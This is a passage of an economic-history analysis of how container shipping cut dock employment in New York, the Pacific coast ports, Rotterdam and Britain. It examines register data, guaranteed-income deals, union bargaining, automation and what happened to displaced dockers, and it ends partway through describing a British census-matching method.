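The figures from 1974 on leave out warehouse and container-repair workers, who had to register from 1969. Carpenters and other craftsmen were counted only from 1957, so the true fall after 1955 was slightly larger than the table shows.

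The register of dockworkers shrank between 1955 and 1962 while the hours of work rose, because the Commission was removing people who had never had full-time work on the docks. Before 1953, hiring bosses had picked men each morning from a crowd at the pier. About 51,000 men worked on the docks in the year to September 1952, but even the busiest days needed only about 20,000, and 17,850 of the 51,000 worked fewer than 100 hours that year. The Commission set out to replace this system with a smaller, regular workforce, a policy known as decasualisation. Twice a year it removed anyone who, without good cause, had not worked or looked for work on at least eight days a month.

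The Commission's *Annual Report 1956-1957* credits this policy with cutting the workforce by "some 18,000", which is too high. The Commission did remove 18,434 names from the register in its first five rounds, but about 8,700 people joined or rejoined during the same two years, so the register fell by fewer than 10,000, from 38,693 to 28,928. The number of longshoremen on the payroll also fell by about 9,000, from 33,551 in 1954 to 24,595 in 1956. The Commission had a reason to prefer the larger figure, because it had to justify its existence to two governors every year.

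Between 1954 and 1962 the number of people who did any dock work fell from 41,333 to 27,134, while the average hours of those who remained rose from 915 a year to 1,549. Measuring the container's effect from the 1952 figure of 51,000 wrongly includes jobs that the Commission had already cut or that had provided very little work.

### The container's share of the fall

Decasualisation continued to shrink the register in the 1960s. According to the Commission's *Tenth Annual Report 1963-1964*, the register fell by 10 per cent in that year, from 27,194 names to 24,605, although the port provided 6 per cent more work. By June 1966, two months after container ships began sailing to Europe, it had 23,507 names. About 16 per cent of the names lost between 1963 and 1996 had therefore gone before those sailings could have had much effect. The remaining 84 per cent is an upper limit on the container's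 share of the loss, but only a rough one, because a few container ships had been sailing along the American coast since 1956.

Other changes reduced dock work after 1966. The employers had long wanted smaller gangs, and dockworkers went on strike over the issue in 1962. Dockworkers also handled the baggage of liner passengers, and the loss of those passengers to airlines probably explains part of the collapse of dock work in Manhattan. Forklifts and bulk loading saved labour on cargo that never went into a container.

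Hours worked are better evidence than the register, which counts names rather than work. Between 1962 and 1979 the port's foreign general cargo grew by 17 per cent, or by 31 per cent if the Commission was counting in short tons in 1962. Hours fell by 57 per cent, so output per hour nearly tripled. At the 1962 rate of work, the cargo of 1979 would have needed between 49 and 55 million hours, but dockworkers worked 18 million. A shortage of cargo cannot explain any of that gap. Smaller gangs and forklifts explain some of it, but the container was the largest change in how the port worked, and most of the hours were lost after 1966.

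According to Greenwald's *The Political Economy of Containerization*, unloading a ship in 1950 sometimes took hundreds of men weeks, while by 1975 a few dozen did it in hours. Greenwald also puts dockside costs at up to half of total costs in 1950 and around 1 per cent in 1975. That drop is hard to reconcile with Bridgman's finding that the labour cost per ton in New York's port fell by only 14 per cent, after inflation, between 1966 and 1975. Unloading a container ship took very little labour, but the port as a whole still had a large payroll.

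The wage bill also helps to explain why demand did so little for the dockworkers. In 1962 their wages came to $145.5 million, about 1.5 per cent of the $9.9 billion value of the port's foreign general cargo. If output per hour had tripled and importers had received the whole saving, the goods would have been about 1 per cent cheaper. Buyers would have had to order three times as much in response to keep the dockworkers' hours from falling.

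### Counting the whole country

By one national count, the United States had 80,000 dockworkers in 1967 and 11,400 in 1986, a fall of 86 per cent. These figures need caution. New York's register listed 22,572 dockworkers in 1967 and between 7,200 and 8,000 in the mid-1980s. If the national figures were right and counted the same kind of worker, New York's share of the country's dockworkers would have risen from 28 per cent to roughly two-thirds, which is very unlikely in a country with busy ports on three coasts.

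The two figures probably count different people. The 1986 figure may cover only those at work and leave out people who stayed on a register and were paid without working. The 1967 figure may include casual workers of the kind New York had already struck off. Part of the 86 per cent would then come from a change in who was counted. New York's hours are a safer guide to the scale of the loss, and they fell by 83 per cent between 1962 and 1995.

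### Pay for days without work

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union, could not stop the container, so it bargained over who would pay for the lost work. The strike of 1962 ended in January 1963 without a decision on gang size, and the US Department of Labor spent the next year and a half studying how the port used its workers. In 1964 the Commission noted that dock work in New York had become regular enough for the two sides to discuss a guaranteed annual wage. Employers could afford such a guarantee only if they knew which workers it covered, so the move from casual hiring to a regular workforce made it possible.

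Dockworkers then received a guaranteed annual income, which paid them for days when there was no work for them. According to the Commission's *Annual Report 1979-1980*, a man without a job for the day reported to a hiring centre and earned credit towards this income if no employer chose him. The Commission revoked the registration of one longshoreman who sent a friend in his place.

The accounts give an upper limit on what the guarantee cost. In the year to September 1979, 11,065 dockworkers and checkers received $265.9 million in wages, guaranteed income, holiday pay and vacation pay. Wages were $203.2 million, so the other three came to $62.6 million, or at most $3.84 for each ton of foreign general cargo. In the year to September 1995, those three payments came to $43.1 million, for a workforce a third of the size. Dockworkers were therefore still receiving guaranteed income almost thirty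 years after container ships began crossing the Atlantic.

Paying dockworkers who reported to a hiring centre changed who bore the loss, but it did not create any work. It may also have kept people on the register, because it gave them a good reason to keep reporting. Each round of decasualisation removed about a thousand names in the late 1960s, but between 115 and 200 in the late 1970s.

The union also tried to keep some of the work itself. When a factory fills and seals a container, no dockworker needs to open it, but somebody has to pack and unpack containers that hold several customers' goods. In 1969 the ILA won what became known as the 50-mile rule, which gave its members the work of packing and unpacking these mixed containers if the goods came from or were going to a place within fifty miles of the port. According to Levinson, the rule covered only a fifth of the port's container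 traffic. The rest created no packing work for dockworkers to claim.

### Did the container close the city's factories?

Levinson's larger claim is that the container also hurt people who never worked on the docks, because it was a major cause of the collapse of New York's industry between 1967 and 1975. Factories had crowded into the city because moving goods was expensive, and being close to suppliers, customers and ships saved money. The container made freight much cheaper to handle, so distance mattered less and manufacturers could move, first to other parts of the United States and then to other countries. In the conference paper *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York*, Levinson adds that the shipping lines' departure for New Jersey devastated the city's economy.

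The timing fits this explanation, because the city's docks emptied in the same years as its factories. Chinitz's forecast that the container would help New York's manufacturers was badly wrong. Levinson also points out that hardly any of the many books on New York's decline mention the port, so earlier writers had not considered and rejected this explanation. He rules out another possible cause, the unusually small size of New York's factories, because small plants across the country were adding jobs faster than large ones in the 1960s and early 1970s.

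The loss of dock jobs cannot have caused much of the damage. The New York side lost 2.2 million days of work between 1963–64 and 1973–74, equal to about 8,500 full-time jobs, while the city's factories lost hundreds of thousands of jobs. If Levinson is right, nearly all of the damage came from manufacturers deciding to move or close.

Those manufacturers also had other reasons to leave or close. Bridgman found that imported clothing was hardly any cheaper to ship in 1970 than in 1966, so the Kennedy Round tariff cuts can explain much of the foreign competition that the city's clothing makers faced in the years Levinson examines. Trucks and new highways had already made it practical to build single-storey factories on cheap land outside cities. Chicago and Detroit also lost factories, though they had no ocean docks. The recession of 1973–75 hurt manufacturers across the country, so ending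 the comparison in 1975 makes the city's losses look worse.

The terminals at Newark and Elizabeth were a short truck journey from Brooklyn, so the city's factories could still use the port, but they lost an advantage over factories farther away. The container therefore partly overlaps with the other explanations. High rents, high wages and traffic had always been reasons to leave New York, and cheaper transport weakened the reasons to stay. Levinson is probably right that the container was one of the causes, but the timing alone cannot show that it was a major one.

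A better test would compare industries that relied on the port with those that did not, street by street if possible. Levinson found that the census had redrawn its districts between 1960 and 1970, so he could draw firm conclusions about small areas in only a few places.

### What demand saved in New York

Rising demand came nowhere near making up for the work lost in loading and unloading ships. Dockworkers worked 17 per cent as many hours in 1995 as in 1962. The port's container traffic has nearly quadrupled since 1995, but even if each container still took as much labour as it did then, the traffic of 2025 would need only about 28 million hours, two-thirds of the 1962 total. Growth in traffic eventually stopped the decline and reversed it for a while. Marine Link (2003) reported that the Commission had agreed to take applications from 252 new dockworkers and checkers at once, after the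 union and the employers jointly asked for 400.

The wider port industry is harder to judge. The warehouse and repair workers who had to register from 1969 numbered 2,163 in 1974 and 1,985 in 1996, so their numbers did not grow as dock jobs disappeared. The number of licensed pier guards fell from 1,756 in 1963 to 412 as cargo moved from open sheds into sealed containers.

Growth is most likely in trucking. In *Port of New York & New Jersey Volumes Continue to Grow*, the regional planning agency NJTPA describes New York as mainly a truck port, with 85 per cent of its volume staying within about 250 miles of the docks. Truck drivers carry most of that volume, and the Commission's register never included them.

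By 1996 Manhattan had 1 per cent of the dock work it had in 1963–64, and Brooklyn and Staten Island had 4 per cent. In Newark and Elizabeth, where the cargo went, dock work grew 68 per cent in the first ten years, but by 1996 it had fallen below its level in 1963–64, before most of the containers came.

The workers who stayed did well. Average wages rose nearly tenfold, from $5,364 in 1962 to $52,203 in 1995, while consumer prices rose about fivefold. With guaranteed income, holidays and vacations, the 1995 average was $64,294. Part of the rise came from longer hours. The average dockworker worked 1,549 hours in 1962 and 1,976 in 1995, and overtime grew from 23 to 43 per cent of the total. Employers met much of the remaining demand by giving existing workers more hours.

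Far less is known about those who left. The Commission recorded how many names it struck off the register, but not what those people earned afterwards. In the early 1960s about 1,500 people a year were leaving the docks through retirement, ill health or a move to another industry. The register shrank by only 870 a year between 1964 and 1980, so attrition could have accounted for most of the decline if employers had replaced fewer of the people who left.

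Records from one harbour aren't enough to tell whether the money that importers and shoppers saved created as many jobs elsewhere as were lost on the docks. Any such jobs were spread across the whole country, and few can have been on the Manhattan waterfront.

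## The US Pacific coast: a union that traded jobs for a share of the gains

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) gave up its work rules on the Pacific coast in advance, while New York's dockworkers bargained over the container after it had arrived. In October 1960 the ILWU agreed to let employers use whatever machinery they liked, in return for a fund that would pay for early retirement and protect members' earnings. Rising demand came closer to making up for lost dock work here than in any other container case. Pacific coast dockworkers worked slightly more hours in 1969 than in 1960, and half as many in 1977. By 2024 employers were again paying for about as many hours as in 1960.

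### Work rules for sale

Kagan (1989), in *How Much Does Law Matter*, traces the union's strength to an 83-day strike in 1934. Federal mediators settled it with one contract for the whole coast and a hiring hall in each port, where union dispatchers sent members to jobs in rotation. Members used their control of hiring to create more work. They limited each sling load, the bundle that a crane lifts aboard, to 2,100 pounds. They also made employers pay longshoremen to unpack and restack cargo that had arrived on pallets. A gang usually had eight men in the ship's hold, and on some jobs half rested while the others worked.

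By the late 1950s trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo. According to *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979), union leaders thought new methods were inevitable and feared that the government would impose a worse settlement if they resisted. In 1957 they decided to let employers buy out the work rules. The employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), made a first payment of $1.5 million under the 1959 contract.

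### What each side got

The union and employers reached their full agreement on 18 October 1960. According to the text in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), employers could change working methods, bring in machines and stop hiring men they did not need. The minimum crew in the hold fell to four, and employers had to add men only when the crew moved cargo by hand, two for unloading and four for loading. The old limit on sling loads remained only where the work had not changed. If the two sides disagreed about the crew size for a new method, the employer's number applied until an arbitrator decided. Employers still could not overload any worker or ignore safety.

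In return, the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, bringing the total to $29 million with the earlier $1.5 million. They raised the money through a charge on each ton of cargo. The annual payment equalled about 5 per cent of their 1960 longshore labour costs. About $3 million a year went towards early retirement, lump sums for retiring workers, and death benefits. The other $2 million backed a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week, which applied if the new methods reduced the work but not if trade slumped. Benefits would shrink if the fund ran short, and a strike that broke the agreement could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day. Employers also agreed not to lay off fully registered workers because of higher productivity, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977).

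Nobody needed the guarantee, because average hours stayed above the minimum until the agreement expired in 1966. The union shared out the unspent money, giving $1,223 to each of 8,726 longshoremen. To qualify, a man had to have been fully registered in June 1960 and still working in June 1966. The benefits covered only people who were already fully registered when the agreement began, so probationary members, casual workers hired by the day and later recruits got no share. Keesling cites an estimate that the employers had gained $120 million, after costs, by 1966.

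### The 1960s: twice the cargo, the same hours

Registered workers fell by 10 per cent, from 16,002 in 1960 to 14,381 in 1970, while container cargo rose from 494,000 tons to 8.74 million. Those two figures suggest that containers were already replacing people, but total cargo and hours worked show something different. Keesling took both from the employers' records, counting all general cargo and a fifth of dry bulk cargo such as grain, which takes much less labour:

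| Year | Cargo, million tons | Longshore hours, millions | Tons per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.02 |
| 1969 | 39.7 | 24.3 | 1.63 | $3.97 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $3.31 |

Between 1960 and 1969 productivity nearly doubled and cargo doubled, so hours worked rose by 2 per cent. The growth in cargo made up for the labour saved, but this case mostly tests the effect of changing the work rules, not of the container. The economist Paul Hartman estimated that output per hour was 32 per cent higher in 1964 than in 1960, mainly because employers no longer had to follow restrictive rules. If the container and total cargo figures use the same kind of ton, containers carried only about a fifth of the cargo in 1970, and the rest had grown by almost 60 per cent since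 1960.

Cheaper dock labour did not cause the growth either. Cargo rose by 57 per cent between 1960 and 1966, but the labour cost per ton rose slightly, and after inflation it fell by only about 8 per cent. Ships spent less time in port, which may have attracted some cargo, but most of the growth must have had causes outside the docks.

Some of the growth in cargo came from the Vietnam War. Kagan writes that the war had filled the Pacific ports with business when containers reached Oakland, and union leaders may have underestimated how the new method would affect their members. Cargo grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1960 to 1965 and by about 10 per cent a year over the next four years. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate, it would have reached about 34 million tons in 1969. Handling that much at 1969 productivity would have taken 13 per cent fewer hours than were worked in 1960.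 Trade with Asia was also expanding for commercial reasons, so the war probably accounts for only part of the faster growth. Even so, hours would probably have fallen during the 1960s without the war.

The register could shrink through attrition, without dismissals. The number of longshoremen, clerks and foremen fell by 31 per cent between 1958 and 1975, from 16,428 to 11,401. In the ten years to 1998, for which there are better records, an average of 4.6 per cent of registered workers left each year. At that rate, a register that admitted nobody new would shrink by 31 per cent in eight years. The union and the employers could therefore keep registering a few newcomers, and the people who lost most were those who would otherwise have been hired.

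### The guarantee that disappeared too soon

In July 1966 the two sides renewed the agreement for five years and raised the employers' payments to $6.9 million a year. A longshoreman aged 62 or over with 25 years' service could now retire with $13,000, up from $7,920. If he stayed on after qualifying, he lost $83.33 for each extra month, up to a total of $3,000. But the new contract dropped the weekly pay guarantee, which had seemed unnecessary. Hours worked peaked that year.

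Dockworkers' hours fell by 19 per cent between 1969 and 1970, although cargo hardly changed. As in New York, most containers needed no packing or unpacking at the docks, and members of the Teamsters, the truck and warehouse workers' union, packed and unpacked many of the mixed ones. In 1969 the ILWU had won an agreement that its members would do this work for PMA companies, but existing contracts with other firms limited the agreement's effect.

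On 1 July 1971 about 15,000 workers began the first coastwide strike since 1948. They wanted a full week's work or pay, more of the container packing, higher wages and no further cuts to gangs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* for 1969 to 1975. The union and employers also disagreed over "steady men", skilled workers whom an employer wanted to keep permanently at one terminal. The union preferred to send them out from the hiring hall because rotation shared the work and kept members loyal to the union.

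President Nixon obtained a court order that sent the strikers back to work in October, after 100 days. They walked out again on 17 January 1972 and stayed out for another 34 days. The main sticking point at the end was how much money the employers would commit to a new pay guarantee. The settlement promised fully registered workers 36 hours' pay a week and probationary workers 18, but capped the employers' liability at $5.2 million a year. At the basic wage of $5.10 an hour that applied from July 1972, this would have covered a full year of 36-hour weeks for only about 545 idle workers, or 4 per cent of those who had gone on strike. New York's dockworkers had a guaranteed annual income by then, and Kagan describes the Pacific version as a guaranteed income for life, but the cap made it less secure than that.

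Employers also agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. In May 1972 a federal judge ruled the tax illegal, and a month later another ruling struck down the older requirement that reserved mixed containers for ILWU members. The government's Pay Board, which was controlling wages to hold down inflation, cut the first year's raise from 72 cents an hour to 42. In 1973 the two sides agreed that the register would shrink only through attrition during the contract, and they raised the annual payment for the guarantee to $6 million.

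The 1960 agreement therefore postponed the conflict over containers for about a decade. Its benefits were designed for an expected decline in work, but that decline started after the guarantee had ended. By then, the men who had received most of the money were retiring, and those still working faced the fall in hours.

### Back to 1960, sixty years later

Kagan's figures, which count all cargo in full, including bulk, show total tonnage rising from 28 million in 1960 to 135 million in 1985, while the labour needed for each ton fell from 0.83 hours to 0.09. Extending the comparison to the present requires estimating cargo from the Pacific Maritime Association's (PMA) own numbers. The *2024 PMA Annual Report* (2024) lists 33.1 million paid hours, 25.2 million for longshore workers and the rest for clerks and foremen. The *2025 PMA Annual Report* (2025) gives 16.76 million loaded twenty-foot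 containers for 2025, close to the 2024 total. The PMA counts each as 17 tons, according to the *PMA Annual Report 2020* (2020), which makes about 285 million tons.

| Period | Demand multiplier | Productivity multiplier | Hours at the end, as a share of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–69 | 2.0 | 1.95 | 102% |
| 1969–77 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 49% |
| 1960–85 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 52% |
| 1985 to 2024–25 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 207% |

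The last row is rough. It leaves out grain, logs, cars and other cargo that did not travel in containers in 2025, and adding them would raise both multipliers. It also compares hours worked with hours paid, and some paid hours are not worked. Mechanics accounted for 4.1 million of the longshore hours in 2024. Without them the total would be 21.1 million, or 11 per cent below the 1960 figure.

Even with those cautions, the table shows two very different periods. While containers were taking over, productivity rose much faster than cargo, and half the hours disappeared. The hours came back after productivity growth slowed. In the Pacific Maritime Association's *1998 Annual Report* (1998), the employers complained of "stagnating and declining productivity" at their terminals. Trade with Asia kept growing, and each extra container needed about as much labour as the one before.

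Demand on the Pacific coast grew faster than productivity only when productivity was barely changing. An optimist could plausibly argue that the later trade was a delayed result of cheaper shipping, because China's factories needed time to grow.

The register followed a similar path. It had 9,645 names at the end of 1998, about the same as in 1985, but 15,759 in 2025, only 243 fewer than in 1960. Almost none of the people on it in 1960 can have benefited from the recovery, since a 25-year-old in 1960 would have been 63 in 1998.

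The work also returned unevenly to the ports that had lost it. In 1998 paid hours rose by 17 per cent in Southern California and fell by 6 per cent in the Pacific Northwest. Workers in Washington and Oregon received 86 per cent of that year's guaranteed pay, and 77 longshoremen in five small ports received a third of all guaranteed pay to longshoremen, an average of $35,631 each. In Los Angeles and Long Beach, the PMA had taken on about 3,500 more casual workers since October 1997 because there were too few people to handle the containers.

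### How large a share?

In 1960 the longshoreman's basic wage of $2.82 an hour was 25 per cent above the average in American manufacturing. By 1986 it was $17.27, or 77 per cent above. The average Pacific longshoreman earned $45,900 a year, almost a quarter more than a production worker in steel or cars, and crane operators made $80,000 or more.

Dockworkers received about an eighth of the possible saving from higher productivity between 1960 and 1985. Labour cost per ton fell from $3.35 to $2.78 while output per hour rose about tenfold. Consumer prices rose about 3.6-fold over those years, so the 1960 cost was equivalent to roughly $12 in 1985. If hourly labour costs had only kept up with prices, the higher productivity would have cut this to about $1.30. The difference between that and the actual $2.78 was the workers' share, which was large enough to double the real cost of an hour of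 their labour, including benefits. Employers and their customers got the rest, although they also had to pay for the cranes, ships and terminals. Kagan concludes that dockworkers took the lion's share of the gains, but that conclusion ignores inflation.

Dockworkers' pay has continued to rise. The basic hourly rate reached $54.85 in 2024, about 80 per cent more than in 1960 after inflation. Night shifts, overtime and skill bonuses raised average hourly pay to $75.16. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) puts average earnings for full-time registered workers at $243,000 in 2024. In 2025 the averages were $236,271 for longshore workers, $263,802 for clerks and $372,563 for foremen.

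These averages cover only fully registered workers who were paid for at least 2,000 hours, and employers have an incentive to publish them during a dispute. Total wages in 2025 were $2.5 billion. Even if casual workers had received none of that, the average for everyone on the register would have been about $159,000, still far above what most manual workers earn.

Charges on cargo still fund part of the benefits, as they did in 1960. The Pacific Maritime Association charges employers $35.13 for each hour of longshore work and $33.58 for each twenty-foot container (*2025 26 Assessment Rates*, 2025). At the container rate, the containers of 2025 would raise about $560 million, nearly a third of the $1.74 billion that benefits cost in 2024–25. A terminal that replaces workers with machines avoids the hourly charge but not the container charge, so pensions depend less on the number of people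 at work than they would under a payroll tax alone. The largest pension was $97,680 a year in 2024 and will be $113,200 in 2028.

### Why Rotterdam's dockers got less

Rotterdam adopted containers in the same years as the Pacific ports and lost a similar proportion of its dockers. Their number fell from 17,000 in 1966 to 10,000 in 1985, while the number of registered dockers on the Pacific coast fell by about two-fifths between 1960 and 1985. The American dockers' bargaining strength therefore seems to have affected their pay more than the number of jobs.

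A young forklift driver at ECT, Rotterdam's largest container company, earned about $22,000 in 1984, working 32 hours a week. The median Dutch manufacturing worker earned the same for 37 hours, so the driver earned about 16 per cent more an hour. Kagan slightly understates Dutch dockers' pay by calling it roughly comparable with manufacturing pay, but the gap was still far smaller than in America. Container crane gangs averaged 10 people at ECT and 18 in Oakland, and Pacific ports charged shipping lines about 25 per cent more to handle a container.

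Shipping companies in both places had expensive equipment and dreaded strikes, so that can't explain the difference. Kagan considers two other causes, one of which is labour law. Dutch unions bargained nationally and tried to keep pay similar across industries, and the state provided generous unemployment benefits and subsidised early retirement for dockers who handled older kinds of cargo. American unions had to win such protection from their own employers, so each had a reason to get as much as it could from them. ECT also hired its staff from outside the port's pool of registered dockers, with the Dutch unions' consent. Kagan is sure the ILWU would have gone on strike over this.

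The other cause is geography, which Kagan thinks may matter more. If Rotterdam became too expensive, a shipping line could use Antwerp, Hamburg, Bremen or Le Havre, where dockers belonged to other unions, and get the boxes to Germany almost as cheaply. But the ILWU covered the Pacific ports from San Diego to Vancouver, Canada, and few customers could avoid those ports.

Comparing two places that differ in several ways cannot show which difference mattered, but Britain provides a little more evidence. It had a state scheme of job guarantees instead of American labour law, yet its dockers also earned much more than manufacturing workers, and foreign ports could not easily replace its own. This favours the geographical explanation, that unions in both countries could win high pay because cargo could not easily go elsewhere, and not because cheaper handling had increased demand.

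The American position has weakened since. The employers wrote in the Pacific Maritime Association's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) that the coast needed to win back container business it had lost to other ports.

### The terminals without drivers

The first automated cargo-handling equipment at Los Angeles began operating in 2014. UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork at the San Pedro Bay Port* (2024) reports that by January 2024 three of the 12 terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach used some automation, and a fourth reportedly planned to. California's legislature required a state agency, the California Workforce Development Board, to commission the study. Its ten-member panel included people from the union, the employers and the port authorities.

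Panel members on both sides doubted that automation had made terminals more productive, safer or cheaper. The researchers found little evidence worldwide that large automated terminals had repaid their cost. They based this conclusion mainly on interviews and earlier literature, and asked terminals to release more operating data. They did not measure how many jobs the automated terminals gained or lost.

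The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers, argues that automation and jobs have grown together. In its 2025 report, it states that the ILWU workforce has grown by 50 per cent since labour agreements first allowed advanced technology in 2002. But that total includes every port on the coast, and most terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach are not automated. A fair test would compare hours worked per container at automated and ordinary terminals, before and after automation.

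Between 2015 and 2021 container traffic at the two ports grew by more than 30 per cent, while their ILWU workforce grew by 11 per cent. Traffic per worker therefore rose by at least 17 per cent, but longer hours or the rush of imports during the pandemic could explain that just as well as machines.

The employers also cite a report by the consultant Martin, which counts nearly 100,000 direct jobs from cargo at the two ports, including trucking, rail and warehouse work. The Pacific Maritime Association adds that the ports support 3.6 million jobs across California. The larger number cannot settle the dispute, because most of those people would keep their jobs if a terminal replaced its drivers.

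Casual workers have the most to lose. More than 10,000 people are on the casual lists at Los Angeles and Long Beach, and they get the work left over by registered members. They can wait several years to join the register, and until then they have no medical benefits or union vote. If automation cuts the number of shifts, the union can protect its registered members by letting fewer casual workers in, just as attrition protected members in 1960.

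The two sides agreed on the current contract in 2023 after 14 months of talks. It raises wages and pensions and, according to the employers, preserves their right to automate. The Pacific Maritime Association's *News & Numbers* gives its term as 1 July 2022 to 1 July 2028, so the next chance to renegotiate that right along the whole coast is less than two years away.

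## Britain: what happened to the dockers over forty years

British dockers had their guarantees largely in law, while American dockworkers had to win theirs from employers. The National Dock Labour Scheme ran from 1947 to July 1989, covering the whole period in which containers replaced breakbulk. Britain also has better evidence about the workers themselves, because its census records link the same men from 1971 to 2011, while New York's records don't cover people after they leave the register.

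According to *Off the Waterfront* (El-Sahli and Upward, 2017), Britain lost more than 90 per cent of its dockers between 1961 and 2001, while employment in the port industry fell by more than 72 per cent. The industry figure is rough because the census changed its definition of the industry in between. In another official series, jobs in ports and docks fell by 82 per cent, from 136,000 in 1968 to 25,000 in 1998.

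### A register backed by law

Before the Scheme, British dockers, like New York's, waited in a crowd for a day's work. Howson's thesis on the Port of London, *From 'Docker' to 'Terminal Operator'* (2004), describes how the Scheme changed this. Only registered employers could hire men to handle other people's cargo in the ports it covered, and only registered dockers could do the work. A national board and its local branches, with equal numbers from unions and employers, controlled the registers. If a docker reported for work and there was none, the board topped up his earnings to a weekly minimum, using a levy on employers' wage bills. In return, he had to take any job the board gave him.

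Firms hired dockers from a daily crowd until 1967, when the government made each docker the permanent employee of one firm, which had to pay him whether or not it had work. Containers helped cause a national strike in 1972, and the Jones–Aldington agreement that followed ruled out compulsory redundancy. If a firm closed, other firms in the port had to take on its men, and the port authority took anyone left over.

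Employers could now cut the register only by not recruiting or by paying men to go. A national severance scheme started in 1973, and recruitment nearly stopped. In London, severance mostly attracted younger men who could find other work. By 1978 the Port of London Authority estimated that 1,278 of its 4,078 dockers were fit only for limited duties. The employment secretary, Norman Fowler, told Parliament in 1989 that taxpayers had spent over £420 million on severance, in 1989 prices, and another £350 million keeping certain ports in business (Hansard, 1989).

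### Down the Thames and out of the Scheme

Container ships first called at British ports in 1966 and soon took over most of the trade that suited containers, around 30 per cent of British trade by weight. London and Liverpool, the two largest ports, were badly placed to handle it because the upper Thames was too shallow for container ships and neither port had good road and rail links inland. Port owners built new container docks at Tilbury, further down the Thames, and at Southampton, and refitted Liverpool in the early 1970s.

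On 2 June 1968 the American Lancer became the first purpose-built container ship to berth at Tilbury. Fifteen men unloaded and reloaded it in 13 hours. With traditional cargo, the job would have taken 176 men four or five days. If those were eight-hour days, the new method needed about one-thirtieth of the labour, a larger gain than the 17.6-fold one McKinsey found for container terminals. The dockers' union had banned container ships at Tilbury that January and kept the ban until April 1970, so it evidently made exceptions.

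Howson took the length of the register from the National Dock Labour Board's annual reports. The South Coast column covers Southampton, Poole and Weymouth:

| Year | All Scheme ports | London | Liverpool | South Coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 74,471 | 29,912 | 15,974 | 2,041 |
| 1965 | 63,615 | 25,309 | 13,589 | 2,020 |
| 1970 | 44,588 | 16,573 | 10,797 | 1,728 |
| 1975 | 31,884 | 9,825 | 7,546 | 2,180 |
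| 1980 | 23,110 | 5,793 | 4,820 | 1,798 |
| 1988 | 9,530 | 1,759 | 1,506 | 785 |

About a sixth of the fall in registered dockers between 1957 and 1988 came before the first container ships arrived, much the same share as in New York. After 1965, London lost 93 per cent of its registered dockers and Liverpool 89 per cent. The South Coast gained dockers in the early 1970s as Southampton's container trade grew, but by 1988 it had lost 61 per cent too.

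Felixstowe, on the east coast, was only a wharf when the government drew up the Scheme, so the Scheme never applied there. In 1967 it handled 1.1 million tons of foreign cargo, against London's 35.2 million. Felixstowe later became Britain's largest container port. In the *Dock Work Bill* debate (Hansard), Fowler told Parliament that the Scheme ports' share of the country's trade had fallen from over 90 per cent to about 70 per cent in twenty years. Ports outside the Scheme had half the trade by value.

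Employers blamed the Scheme for this shift, and Howson agrees that strikes drove shipping lines away. But changing the Scheme would not have made the Thames deeper, and Southampton built up a container trade under the same Scheme. The Scheme probably had more effect on which port gained the cargo than on whether London's old docks lost it.

Fowler also argued that work outside the Scheme was growing. He first told Parliament that the number of dockers there had risen by a third in ten years, to around 4,000, and later the same afternoon that it had doubled. The gain was therefore between 1,000 and 2,000 jobs, while the register lost 17,600. As in New York, most of the jobs did not move with the cargo.

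The cargo has since moved again. PortNews' *UK container cargo rises 10% in 2025* (2026) reports that London handled 19.6 million tonnes of container cargo in 2025 and Felixstowe 19.3 million. London Gateway, a newer terminal on the lower Thames, had opened a fourth berth. The Department for Transport's *Port freight quarterly January to March 2026* reports that Felixstowe's container traffic fell another 16 per cent in early 2026, partly because a large customer moved to London Gateway.

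### Seven thousand redundancies

Fowler announced in April 1989 that the government would abolish the Scheme, promising more investment and more jobs in the ports. The *Dock Work Act 1989* took effect on 3 July. Employers' delaying tactics kept the dockers from striking until a week later, after they had lost the Scheme's protection. The government offered up to £35,000 to any registered docker made redundant and split the cost with his employer.

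Ministers had estimated that the redundancies might cost the state £25 million over three years, but they cost it £132 million. Hansard's *Dock Labour* records that 7,074 of the 9,220 registered dockers, or 77 per cent, took redundancy. The total cost was £231.3 million, or about £32,700 each. The government concluded that the ports had been more overmanned than anyone had realised. By March 1991 employers had made redundant, or given notice to, 66 per cent of registered dockers in London, 58 per cent in Liverpool and all 149 in Aberdeen, according to Hansard's *Dock Labour Scheme* (1991).

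It is less clear that the ports needed so few dockers. By Fowler's own figures, ports outside the Scheme had nearly a third of Britain's dockers and handled 30 per cent of its trade by weight, so their dockers moved no more tons each than those in the Scheme. Different cargoes need very different amounts of labour, so this comparison can't settle the question. But employers replaced some of the men they dismissed. Between spring 1989 and 1992, the number of dock workers at former Scheme ports fell by 5,590, from 12,656 to 7,066, which was about 1,500 fewer than the number of redundancies. Clement (1993), in *State compensation scheme misused to 'casualise' docks*, reported a Cardiff Business School finding that many firms had taken dockers back on worse terms. In a survey of 800 former registered dockers, more than 80 per cent felt they had no choice about leaving.

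### Following 397 dockers

El-Sahli and Upward compared dockers' working lives with those of similar men in other jobs. They used the Office for National Statistics' Longitudinal Study, which links the census records of everyone in England and Wales born on four particular days of the year, about 1 per cent of the population. Among 124,335 men in work in April 1971, they found 397 dockers and followed them through the censuses of 1981, 1991, 2001 and 2011.

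They could not simply compare dockers with other manual workers, because the dockers were four years older on average, far more often unskilled, and lived in areas with higher unemployment. So they estimated, from each man's age, marital status, qualifications, region and neighbourhood, how likely he was to be a docker. They then compared each docker with up to 100 men in the same skill class, outside the transport industry, whose estimated probability was almost the same as his. They found matches for 361 dockers among 11,886 other men. The effect at each census is the average, over all matched dockers, of

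docker's outcome − weighted average outcome of his matches

where the outcome is 1 if a man is in work, for example, and 0 if he is not.

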